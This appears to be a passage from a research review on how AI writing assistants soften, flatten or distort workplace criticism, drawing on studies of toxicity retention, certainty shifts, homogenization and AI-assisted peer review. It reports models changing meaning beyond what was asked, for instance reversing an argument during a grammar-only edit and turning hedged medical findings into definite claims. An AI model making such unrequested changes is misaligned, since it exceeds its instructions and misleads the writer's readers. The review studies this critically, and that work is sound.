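| Model | Request | Words changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Grammar only | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish, keep tone | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | Polish | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | More professional | 29% | 60% | 81% |
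| Llama-3.1-8B | Grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish, keep tone | 37% | 64% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | More professional | 63% | 28% | 42% |

Both models largely preserved tone when asked only to correct grammar. Asking for a more professional message removed the most tone. Even Qwen3-14B, which generally changed tone less, removed 40% of the toxicity signal. Llama's professional versions were also typically 50% longer than the originals. The effect of asking for a more professional message is probably the most important result for offices, where "make this more professional" is an obvious request.

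Asking the models to keep the tone gave mixed results. Qwen3-14B changed almost nothing, which protects the signal but does little to polish the message. Llama kept 64% of the toxicity signal, up from 42% without the instruction, even though it rewrote slightly more of the words (37%).

The request can also affect how certain a text sounds. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, recent GPT models added unsupported qualifications when asked to check a paper's claims, but not when asked only to polish it.

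### Emails in a simulated HR job

The MEZZO messages come mostly from strangers online. Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, studied something closer to work. They built a game in which the player is an HR officer at a fictional company and has to write difficult emails. In the five scenarios, the player

- turns down a new engineer's request for a private office,
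- reconciles two colleagues who have stopped talking to each other,
- tells a remote employee with a new baby to come back to the office,
- finds out why a veteran engineer is unhappy, and
- offers a dismissed engineer his job back if he recognizes what he did wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues analyzed more than 600 emails that were written by human players, written by AI models, or drafted by players and rewritten by models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each email from 1 to 7 for empathy and for formality.

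The models' own emails were nearly all both formal and empathetic, while the human emails varied much more. When models rewrote human drafts, the drafts moved toward this style, and those furthest from it changed the most. One player told the remote employee that the company was "very rigid" about its policies and made no allowance for special circumstances. Claude 3.5 Haiku's version congratulated him on his newborn son and mentioned "our upcoming workplace changes". The empathy score rose by 5 points, out of a maximum possible rise of 6. The score doesn't measure whether the employee would still learn that the company makes no exceptions.

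The human emails probably overstate how varied real office email is, because the players had no job to lose and some were plainly fed up after repeatedly failing a scenario. One reply to the request for a private office read, in full, "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." Only two people checked the tone scores, and they rated just four of the emails.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked Qwen 3 30B to rewrite AI-written emails so that they would score 1 out of 7 on both empathy and formality. The model failed to make them cold and casual, but it did better after seeing examples of curt emails written by human players.

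Even with examples, though, curt human emails remained less predictable to Qwen than its own attempts at curtness. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a model. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity was about 39 for curt human emails, 16 for other human emails, and 2.4 for Qwen's attempts at curt emails. Examples lowered the figure for curt human emails to about 11. The test covered only one model, and people rarely need an email that cold, but a writer who wants to sound blunt may have to give the assistant examples.

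### Who decides that an email worked

Emails by the best models passed more than twice as often as those by people. Across all the scenarios, human players passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. Weaker models did about as well as people, at 22 to 28%.

Having a model rewrite a person's draft often worked better than having either write alone. In the private-office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku passed about 40% of the time when they wrote alone and almost always when they rewrote a human draft. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many of the human drafts had the right message in the wrong tone. If so, the models kept enough of the message for the emails to succeed.

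However, GPT-4o played the recipients and decided which emails passed, and models may favor the way models write. The models also wrote longer emails than people did, and their pass rates fell when the researchers limited their emails to human lengths. With that limit, Kimi K2 passed 30% of the time and Qwen 3 passed 14%. Both still did better than the human players, but the human pass rate in that comparison was 6% instead of 23.5%, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

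Judges from other companies also preferred the strongest models' emails to human ones and tended to pass more human emails after a rewrite. They disagreed more about whether a rewritten human draft was better than an email the model wrote alone. Even the most capable judges agreed only moderately on which emails should pass, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

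Some of the disagreement was about tact, which Nguyen and colleagues defined separately for each scenario. In three of the five scenarios, stronger judges preferred more tactful emails than weaker judges did. For example, GPT-4o praised an email that turned down the private office while pointing out the job's benefits, including higher pay. Gemini 3 Flash judged the mention of money condescending, and an employee might reasonably agree with either model.

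The game's rules also gave little credit for candor. In the private-office scenario, the judge was instructed that the email should convince the engineer and that "What he actually thinks should matter less." In the return-to-office scenario, the company was worried that it had fallen behind a competitor, but the player was told to keep this from the employee, so a fully honest email would have broken the rules.

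The scenario about the dismissed engineer comes closest to testing criticism, because he has to understand what he did wrong. GPT-4o played the engineer and was told to pretend to understand an unclear email, admitting his confusion only in a private note to the game's developers. The researchers defined tact for this scenario so that a very soft or apologetic tone counts as tactless, because it plays down the mistake. Combining human and AI writing helped less here than in any other scenario when GPT-4o was the judge, but it helped a great deal when GPT-5.2 was. Under GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Haiku passed 10% of the time alone and 62.5% when it rewrote a human draft.

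The pass rates therefore show that AI rewriting makes emails more persuasive to AI readers under these rules. They can't show that a real employee would have been more satisfied, let alone better informed.

### Hostility is not candor

MEZZO mainly measures hostility, but a candid message needn't be hostile. The polite but exact note about the double-counted refunds contained no profanity, exclamation marks or words in capitals for an assistant to delete. If a message like this did contain an insult, removing it would probably make the message more useful, because the recipient could think about the refunds instead.

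General measures of toxicity barely register professional criticism. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 313 sentences from reviews of scientific papers. Human annotators had judged 131 of them toxic, under a broad definition that included sarcasm, personal attacks and sweeping criticism without helpful detail. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave the sentences an average score of 0.03 out of 1, and none scored above 0.32. So a model could remove everything such a detector picks up and leave harsh professional criticism almost as it was, or it could blunt the criticism without changing the score much.

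Some of what Llama deleted matters for criticism. Intensifiers can show how serious a problem is, as in "this is a very serious error" rather than "this is an error". Anger can too, as when a normally calm engineer swears about a safety valve.

The two controls can't show whether such information survived. If a model changed "the launch will fail" to "I have some concerns about the launch", the topic would be the same and the sentiment would still be negative. Measured retention would be near-perfect on both controls, even though the reader had lost the most important part of the message.

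People can prefer a softer version of a criticism even when it conveys less. Luo and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite 35 of the toxic sentences in a friendlier way while keeping the original criticism, and human evaluators preferred the rewrite in 28 cases. In one of these, a reviewer's complaint that the notation was "wrong and confusing" became a comment that it "could benefit from clarification and correction to avoid confusion." An author could more easily read that as a request for tidier notation than as notice of an error. The evaluators rejected another rewrite, in which the model had turned a complaint that a paper's novelty was only "incremental" into praise. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, and current ones may well avoid a mistake that crude.

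Workplace tools may face the same trade-off. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that rewrites hostile comments on other programmers' code. Its small rewriting model scored 95% for changing the style of the comments and 67% for preserving their content. Content-preservation scores usually measure how similar two texts are, so the 67% doesn't necessarily mean that a third of the comments lost their point. The model performed worst on comments with complicated technical content. Ten professional developers tried the extension for two weeks and generally liked it, but the trial didn't measure whether they fixed more bugs.

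### Evidence from human readers and commercial assistants

To test candor directly, researchers could collect criticisms of problems whose seriousness is known, have a current commercial assistant polish them, and ask readers how serious each problem seems. Several studies have used parts of this design.

The most encouraging result comes from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, in which people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote short comments on performances such as a presentation. Human evaluators then saw a performance's intended rating and chose between a comment written for that rating and one written for a different one. They picked the matching comment about 71% of the time when people had written the comments and 76% when models had. They also preferred the models' comments to the human ones in 66% of direct comparisons.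 The models relied more than people did on hedging and similar ways of keeping a polite distance, but their comments on good and bad performances were at least as easy to tell apart as people's were.

These models were writing from scratch and were told exactly how good the performance was supposed to be. But an assistant that polishes a draft has to infer the writer's opinion from the wording. This suggests telling the assistant how serious the problem is before asking it to help.

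Softer wording can also improve a conversation without changing its subject. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, had 1,574 people discuss gun regulation online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, GPT-3 suggested politer or more understanding versions of one participant's messages. Participants accepted two thirds of these suggestions. The accepted versions contained more hedges and more positive emotion than the originals, but the mix of topics stayed the same.

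The assistant's suggestions led people to rate the conversation more highly and made them more willing to respect their opponents' views, particularly the partners of those who used the assistant. Writers kept control, since they could edit a suggestion or send their own words. But a discussion of gun policy has no error to fix, so it can go well even if neither person learns exactly how strongly the other disagrees.

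Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, had Gemini 3.0 Flash pass on the important parts of a text 100 times in a row. Readers found the final versions more polished and credible than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them and felt less emotional impact.

Strong emotion faded the most. An excited post about a new job fell from an intensity of about 5 out of 7 to 1.5, ending below a post that had started much calmer. Posts expressing disgust mostly turned into posts expressing hope. The posts went through 100 rewrites, which no office email does, and the task was closer to summarizing than to polishing, so the result is more relevant to a complaint that managers repeatedly summarize with AI as it moves up a company.

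The closest evidence on current commercial assistants is *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), which had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as word length and contractions. Each feature moved in the same direction under all three models. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the vocabulary became more varied. GPT-5.4 changed the style least, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed it most, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference, and asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

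Words associated with emotion became 14% more common in the stories these models rewrote, which fits Chen and Chen's finding that polished messages sound more distressed and empathetic. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), AI edits of essays likewise added slightly more positive and trusting words, even where the original may have been critical.

Van Nuenen's study covers style rather than what readers understood, and none of the stories criticized anyone's work. One of its smaller results could still matter for criticism. The rewritten stories used fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", even when the models had instructions to preserve the author's voice.

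## Rewriting tests of meaning: stance, certainty and sameness

A polished message can sound much like the original and still make a different claim. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* looked for such changes by comparing essays that people wrote with and without a model's help, and by having models revise essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

### Essays that stay neutral

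In the first test, 100 Americans each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a built-in assistant, GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. Of those 55, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and 27 relied heavily on the model's text.

Another model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without an assistant. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else was with theirs.

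The study assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let the model write for them, so the heavy users might have written more neutral essays even without it. A fully randomized comparison would compare all 55 people with access to the 45 without, but the light users would dilute any effect. "It depends" is also a reasonable answer to the essay question. The result is a warning for people who ask an assistant to review a colleague's plan without first telling it their own opinion, but it is weak evidence that models remove opinions people already hold.

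### Edits that change the argument

The second test doesn't have this problem. Eighty-six university students wrote essays in 2021 for or against self-driving cars, then revised them after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's own. In five separate requests, they asked the models to make a general revision, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay and expand it.

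The researchers measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The students' own revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions. The models' revisions moved them further and in roughly the same direction, to a region that had contained none of the human essays. Even requests for minimal edits and grammar corrections produced sizable shifts.

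One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to correct the grammar, it made two changes that the grammar did not require. It removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the advantages. The essay still concluded that America was not ready, but its reasoning no longer supported that conclusion.

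Even when asked to fix only the grammar, the models had also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording and so could prompt larger changes. Chen and Chen's grammar requests, which included no such comments, changed very few words. An employee who pastes in her manager's comments along with her draft may therefore risk larger changes than one who pastes in the draft alone. The comments can't fully explain the changes, though, because the researchers found that including them generally made the models less likely to push essays in the same direction.

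Embeddings are also a crude measure of meaning. They respond to style and topic as well as to claims, so the size of a shift doesn't establish whether the argument changed. The reversed comparison about self-driving cars, for example, uses nearly the same words as the original, so it could produce only a small shift. This may be why *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), another large study, reached a more reassuring conclusion. It used a different embedding model to compare originals with versions that older language models had polished or reworded. It found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, and concluded that the core content survived. Such scores can't rule out reversals like the one Claude Haiku introduced.

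### Whether assistants add hedges or remove them

Epistemic hedges report real doubt ("I only checked March"), while courtesy hedges soften a request ("it might be worth another look"). The common complaint that AI hedges everything mixes the two. An assistant could remove an epistemic hedge and add a courtesy hedge in the same message.

Most of the evidence on epistemic hedges comes from science and medicine, where writers state their degree of certainty with care. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models reword 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each original or its rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which. In a check with 129 people, participants agreed only weakly with one another about certainty, but the judge model matched their average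 opinion better than a typical individual did.

Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24 to 38% of the medical ones. Most models raised certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. In one case, a radiologist wrote that lung disease might explain an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated that it did. In the radiology sentences, however, Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

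Larger models made such changes too. This table shows how often they changed the certainty of scientific findings when rewriting them in the style of *The New York Times*, and of radiology sentences when paraphrasing them:

| Model | Science news: more certain | Science news: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
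| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of scientific findings twice as often as it raised it, but did the opposite with the radiology sentences. So whether even a single model tends to raise or lower certainty can depend on the kind of text.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty reduced the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty from 51% to 40%. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the remaining errors overstated and understated certainty about equally often. A reader who knows that an assistant usually overstates certainty can discount what it writes, but she can't correct for errors that go in either direction.

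Repeated rewriting can increase certainty further. After one paraphrase by Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% of the radiology sentences were more certain than the originals, and after five, 40% were. In the scientific sentences, nearly all the change came with the first rewrite. A warning that several managers reword in turn might therefore become steadily more definite than the person who raised it intended.

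Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found a stronger tendency in the same direction. They marked 9,184 places in 1,200 clinical documents where a phrase such as "possible" or "no evidence of" showed how sure the writer was about a condition. Three models then summarized the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them in plain language for patients.

The models left out about half or more of the conditions. When they kept a condition, they preserved its original level of certainty only 34 to 46% of the time. In 38 to 45% of cases they dropped the qualifying phrase and stated the condition as definite, while they added doubt in only about 1 to 2%. Instructions to preserve uncertain statements raised the share they kept to 43 to 63%. Failure to recognize doubt does not fully explain these errors, because Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time when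 Du and colleagues asked it directly how certain a phrase was.

These figures probably overstate how often doubt became certainty. More than a third of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which express no doubt. The scoring also relied on a fixed list of qualifying phrases, so it may have missed doubts that a model expressed in everyday words not on the list. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the automatic marking was 82% accurate. Summarizing a hospital record also requires more cutting than polishing an email does.

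Clinicians who edit AI-drafted notes also seem to find them slightly too certain. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared nearly 63,000 sections of AI-drafted notes with the clinicians' final versions. In about 90% of the sections, the clinicians did not replace any hedging language. Where they did, they made 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain. These counts can't show whether the clinicians were correcting the drafts or protecting themselves.

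### When the request invites caution

Models asked to make a text stand up to criticism can weaken or drop its claims. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* studied 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for versions that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

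Some of this caution was justified. Two PhD students compared the full papers with rewrites in which GPT-6 Astra had tried to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. Both described 18 of its changes as retractions, and they agreed that 13 were warranted and only one was unnecessary. The qualifications that models added were less useful. Of 60 added by three models, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. Four other readers rated how certain the authors sounded, giving these cautious rewrites an average of 3.4 out of 5 and merely polished ones 4.4.

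*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* found that models don't add such caveats when asked only to polish. But a small change in the request can matter. In a preliminary test with invented data, *Paper Pilot* (2026) asked two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. All 45 rewrites strengthened the claims or removed hedges. An office worker who asks for a "compelling" warning may get one that sounds more certain than she is. If she asks for an "airtight" email, she may get caveats she doesn't believe.

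### What word counts show

Several studies have counted hedges in text that models wrote from scratch. In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland (2025) compared ChatGPT's argumentative essays with those of British university students. ChatGPT used significantly fewer hedges and also fewer boosters, which are words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. *Taking a stance*, by the same researchers, found that ChatGPT expressed degrees of certainty less often than A-level students writing on the same topics. Such essays give readers fewer signs of doubt or conviction. That would matter in criticism, where a colleague needs to know which objections the writer would insist on.

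The pattern also appeared when people and models tried to persuade someone taking a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), the people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models.

By contrast, *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) found that what it called performed hesitancy was about twice as common in the models' texts as in texts by human experts or non-experts. It counted performed hesitancy separately from markers of genuine uncertainty. A simple list of hedging words would not distinguish the two, so studies can report different amounts of hedging because they count different things.

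Models hedged more than people did in the two settings closer to office criticism, the feedback on presentations and the gun-policy conversations. On balance, the evidence suggests that assistants remove epistemic hedges more often than they add them when asked only to reword a text, and that they add courtesy hedges when the task calls for tact. Asking them to check or defend claims can bring epistemic hedges back, especially with recent GPT models.

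The worst result for the budget note would combine the two tendencies. An assistant might turn "The March refunds are in twice, and I haven't checked April" into "It might be worth revisiting the March refunds when you have a moment." The new version is vague about an error she is sure of, and it omits that she hasn't checked April. Nobody has yet measured how often assistants do this to criticism at work.

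### When sameness loses information

Homogenization occurs when many people's writing converges on a common style or content. Sourati and colleagues found signs of it in about 780,000 stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 onward. The texts varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's release. Some of this might have happened anyway, since the abstracts were already becoming more alike, and the amount of AI use in the news articles did not predict the decline in variation. The researchers therefore had three older models rewrite texts from before ChatGPT. The variance in complexity generally fell, by 21 to 50% where the drop was statistically significant.

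Whether a fall in variance harms readers depends on what the variation meant. Suppose the harshness of a criticism is the sum of two independent parts. The first, S, is how serious the writer thinks the problem is, and the second, W, is how harshly that person usually writes. For a reader who doesn't know the writer, the correlation between harshness and seriousness is

√(Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(W))).

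If both parts have a variance of 1, the total variance is 2 and the correlation is about 0.71. Now suppose an assistant cuts the total variance in half. It could do so in three ways:

- It removes the differences in personal style, and the correlation rises to 1.
- It removes the differences in seriousness, and the correlation falls to 0.
- It shrinks both equally, and the correlation stays at 0.71, provided that readers can still notice the smaller differences.

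A 50% fall in variance could therefore leave criticism perfectly clear, useless or unchanged. To find out which, researchers need to know what the writers thought. Chen and Chen had human ratings of the original messages to compare with the polished ones, but most studies of homogenization have nothing similar.

The example also suggests that an assistant would help a new manager more than a long-time colleague. The manager may not know that one engineer calls every typo a disaster while another calls a fire "a slight concern." If the engineers told an assistant how serious each problem was, and it removed those habits from the wording, the manager would understand both of them better. A colleague of ten years already allows for their habits, so she would gain little and could lose a familiar signal.

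Much of the variation in the existing studies concerns who is writing. Sourati and colleagues trained software to guess authors' traits from their original texts, then applied it to rewritten ones. For gender, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.62, with chance at 0.50, so it kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. For age group, it kept only about 15%. But the software wasn't retrained on rewritten texts, and its errors were consistently skewed, for example toward older authors and Democrats. Retraining could therefore reverse part of the loss. At work, hiding a critic's age or gender might even help, because readers would have to judge the criticism itself.

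Van Nuenen also found that the personal stories became hard to tell apart by style after models rewrote them. He tried to match each rewritten story to its original among 300 candidates, using measures such as word length and letter patterns. The match was correct 14% of the time for GPT-5.4 but only 1 to 2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random guessing would be correct 0.3% of the time. A person would easily match the stories by their plots, so the rewrites lost individual style but not necessarily information about events.

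Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced embellishments such as longer words and extra emotional language by about half, but did much less to protect first-person pronouns. If the same holds for criticism, "keep my voice" may limit the flourishes an assistant adds without stopping it from deleting something the writer considers important.

AI suggestions can also make writing more alike by moving everyone toward one group's habits. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English, some of them with GPT-4o suggesting how to finish each sentence. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans and sometimes described their own food and festivals as an outsider would. Suggested text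 made up 53% of the Indian participants' writing and 42% of the Americans'.

One of the four tasks was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave, for which the assistant often suggested stock phrases such as "finds you well." If everyone opens an email that way, little is lost, because the opening contained no information about the request. More would be lost if a boss could have told from an employee's usual degree of deference how hard it was for her to ask, and the suggested phrasing replaced it.

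Models also do not always change content in the same direction. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several openly available models improve argumentative texts, including the self-driving-car essays. The models shortened most of the longer texts by merging sentences, and the English texts became more negative in tone, although the researchers had expected models to favor positivity. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found more positive and more negative words in the same essays after different models had edited them. A reader who assumes that AI always makes an argument more positive could therefore adjust for its effect in the wrong direction.

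Convergence on the same content is more dangerous when an organization asks several people for their judgment precisely because they might notice different mistakes. If n reviewers make errors of similar size, and any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent reviewers. Ten reviewers with unrelated errors count as ten. If they use the same assistant and it raises the correlation to 0.3, they count as about 2.7. The 0.3 is invented, and no study here measured it for workplace criticism. If the reviewers form their own opinions and the assistant only gives them the same greeting, r stays at zero and the organization still has ten opinions. If they all let the assistant decide what is wrong with the plan, ten similar reviews could look like strong agreement when they contain little more than the assistant's opinion.

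## Experiments with writers: what people say when AI helps them say it

In experiments with writers, researchers give some people AI help and compare what they send with what others send without it. The people with AI help decide what to give the assistant and how much of its answer to keep, as they would at work. Rewriting tests leave out both decisions because they start with a finished text and end with the model's output.

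### The ICLR 2025 trial

The largest of these experiments took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference that received 11,603 papers and assigned each to about four reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that commented on reviews but did not rewrite them.

The system gave the paper and the review to several linked copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which looked for criticisms that were vague, unprofessional, or already answered in the paper. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted comments that only that reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. Authors saw only the final review.

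Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly sorted the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were assigned to get feedback. Among the reviews assigned to get feedback, 18,946 received comments, usually three or four each. The system rated another 2,692 good enough to leave alone, and 829 sets of comments failed automatic quality checks.

| | Feedback arm | Control arm |
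|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 22,467 | 22,364 |
| Reviews revised | 26.6% of those that received comments | 9.4% |
| Average words added to a review | 21 | 7 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
| Average length of authors' replies, in words | 855 | 807 |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to them, in words | 116 | 110 |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

(For acceptance, the feedback arm means papers with at least one review selected for feedback.)

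The two revision rates aren't quite comparable, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the system classified as needing no help. But even if nobody revised a review that received no comments, the rate for the whole feedback arm would be 22.4% (5,031 of 22,467 reviews), still 13 points above the control group's.

Being in the feedback arm added an average of 14 words to a review. Reviewers who revised after getting comments added about 80, but they had chosen to revise. They also tended to submit early and may have been more conscientious to begin with.

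Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, to judge whether the revisions were more informative. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, the conference's own summary by Zou and Thakkar, presents this as an improvement in 89% of cases. However, the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and nearly three quarters of the reviews that received comments did not change. Length may also have swayed the raters. Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment by Goldberg and others in which length strongly influenced people's judgments of review quality.

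The feedback barely affected the verdicts. Reviewers in the feedback arm were slightly more likely to change a score, but their average scores moved no more than the control group's, and the difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. Among reviewers who received comments, those who revised were more likely to lower their soundness score and raise their stated confidence. Spelling out an objection may have convinced some reviewers that it was serious, or perhaps those already having second thoughts were more likely to reopen the review.

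These scores record each reviewer's verdict separately from its wording, and few studies of feedback have such a record. Researchers could use them to test candor by asking readers to guess the score from each version of a review. The two raters only said which version they preferred, so the 89% doesn't show whether the reviewer's opinion of the paper became clearer to its authors.

One reviewer in the study had written that three theorems relied on "a strong assumption". The system asked why this was a problem, and the reviewer revised the comment to name two earlier papers that had gone beyond the assumption and explain what the authors could add. The new comment was far more useful, but it was also milder, because the reviewer now described the assumption as "an avenue for future work". The authors may therefore have learned less about how much the problem counted against them.

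In another case, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system offered two sample questions about other tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. So some of the added detail came from the model, not from thoughts the reviewer had been holding back.

The system could also push reviewers toward softer claims. Its instructions include the example of a reviewer who wrote that a method "will NEVER work well in high dimensions" and cited four papers in support. They recommend advising the reviewer to avoid such absolute statements and call the point a concern about scalability. This example appears under personal attacks and inappropriate remarks, although it attacks nobody. If the reviewer was right, the authors would learn less from the softer version. Such advice was probably rare, since the five main types of comment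 that Thakkar and colleagues identified were all requests for some kind of detail.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers who had received comments and interviewed nine. Twenty-nine of the 51 had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so they were unusually engaged. Of the 19 who described their changes, nine added explanations or examples, six clarified their wording, and five gave the authors more concrete guidance. One wrote, "Some language changes, but not my decisions."

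Reviewers disagreed about whether they wanted this kind of help. One was glad the system reminded him to be polite. Another said "It's like a critic" and refused to reopen a review he had finished. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, so a workplace tool that comments on managers' feedback might have the least effect on the most senior people, whose criticism may matter most.

### Why a question can add what a rewrite can't

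Suppose the woman who found the budget error writes only, "The refunds might be a touch high." Call her real opinion S, her draft D and the assistant's rewrite R. If the assistant sees nothing except the draft, then

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D),

where I(S; R) is the number of bits of information that the rewrite provides about her opinion, and I(S; D) is the number that the draft provides. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. A rewrite can lose some of what the draft revealed about her opinion, but it can't reveal more, because she never typed the $40,000. If the assistant asks "How much too high, and how do you know?", she can write a new draft that tells her colleague both.

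The inequality is about what an ideal reader could work out. A real reader may learn more from a tidy paragraph than from a muddled one, so rewriting can still help. An assistant may also have information about the subject that the writer lacks. The ICLR system had the paper, and when one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model, it pointed to a table that seemed to contain the answer. The reviewer then asked about a newer version of Llama, so the authors didn't have to answer a needless question. The system seldom made corrections like this, because the reviewer's mistake had to be certain and the system had to quote the passage that proved it.

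Similar coaching seems to help students. *Calibrated Generative AI as Meta-Reviewer* (2025) describes a study of EvaluMate, a chatbot that critiques the comments Chinese secondary school students write on each other's English essays. With its help, the students wrote more specific comments that were easier to act on. *Level Up Peer Review in Education* (2025), a small study of a system that combined AI help with game-like rewards, also found that students' feedback became more specific, which was what students without the system struggled with most.

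However, questions make the writer do more work, and many people turn to an assistant to do less. A writer with a sound but vague worry might also delete it if she can't supply the details. Counting the objections that disappeared from the revised ICLR reviews would show how often this happens.

### When the assistant suggests the words

Most other experiments have suggested wording to participants. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) review the early ones in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*. In 2020, Hohenstein and Jung found that short suggested replies changed how people wrote and led them to trust their conversation partners more, possibly because the suggestions used more positive emotional language. In 2023, Hohenstein and colleagues reported that people may think less of a message if they believe AI helped write it. The same year, Argyle and colleagues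 studied conversations about gun policy and found that suggested politer rephrasings did not systematically shift people's positions.

Suggested wording can also affect how self-assured people sound. In *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) had 738 Americans write an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and others had GPT-4 suggest how to continue each sentence, in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. People who got suggestions wrote emails about two thirds longer in less time. AI text made up 55% of the average email when the suggestions were self-assured and 45% when they were hesitant.

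The researchers randomly assigned the style of the AI's suggestions, so it had nothing to do with how strongly people felt they deserved the promotion. Yet people took about half their text from the suggestions. Such an email could mislead a manager who reads confidence as a sign of conviction. A budget warning could mislead in the same way, although these emails were promotion requests, not criticism, and nobody sent them.

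In *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), about 400 people wrote about gratitude with one of two kinds of AI support. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many feelings, thoughts or facts they disclosed. But gratitude is much easier to express than criticism, so the result may not apply to critical feedback.

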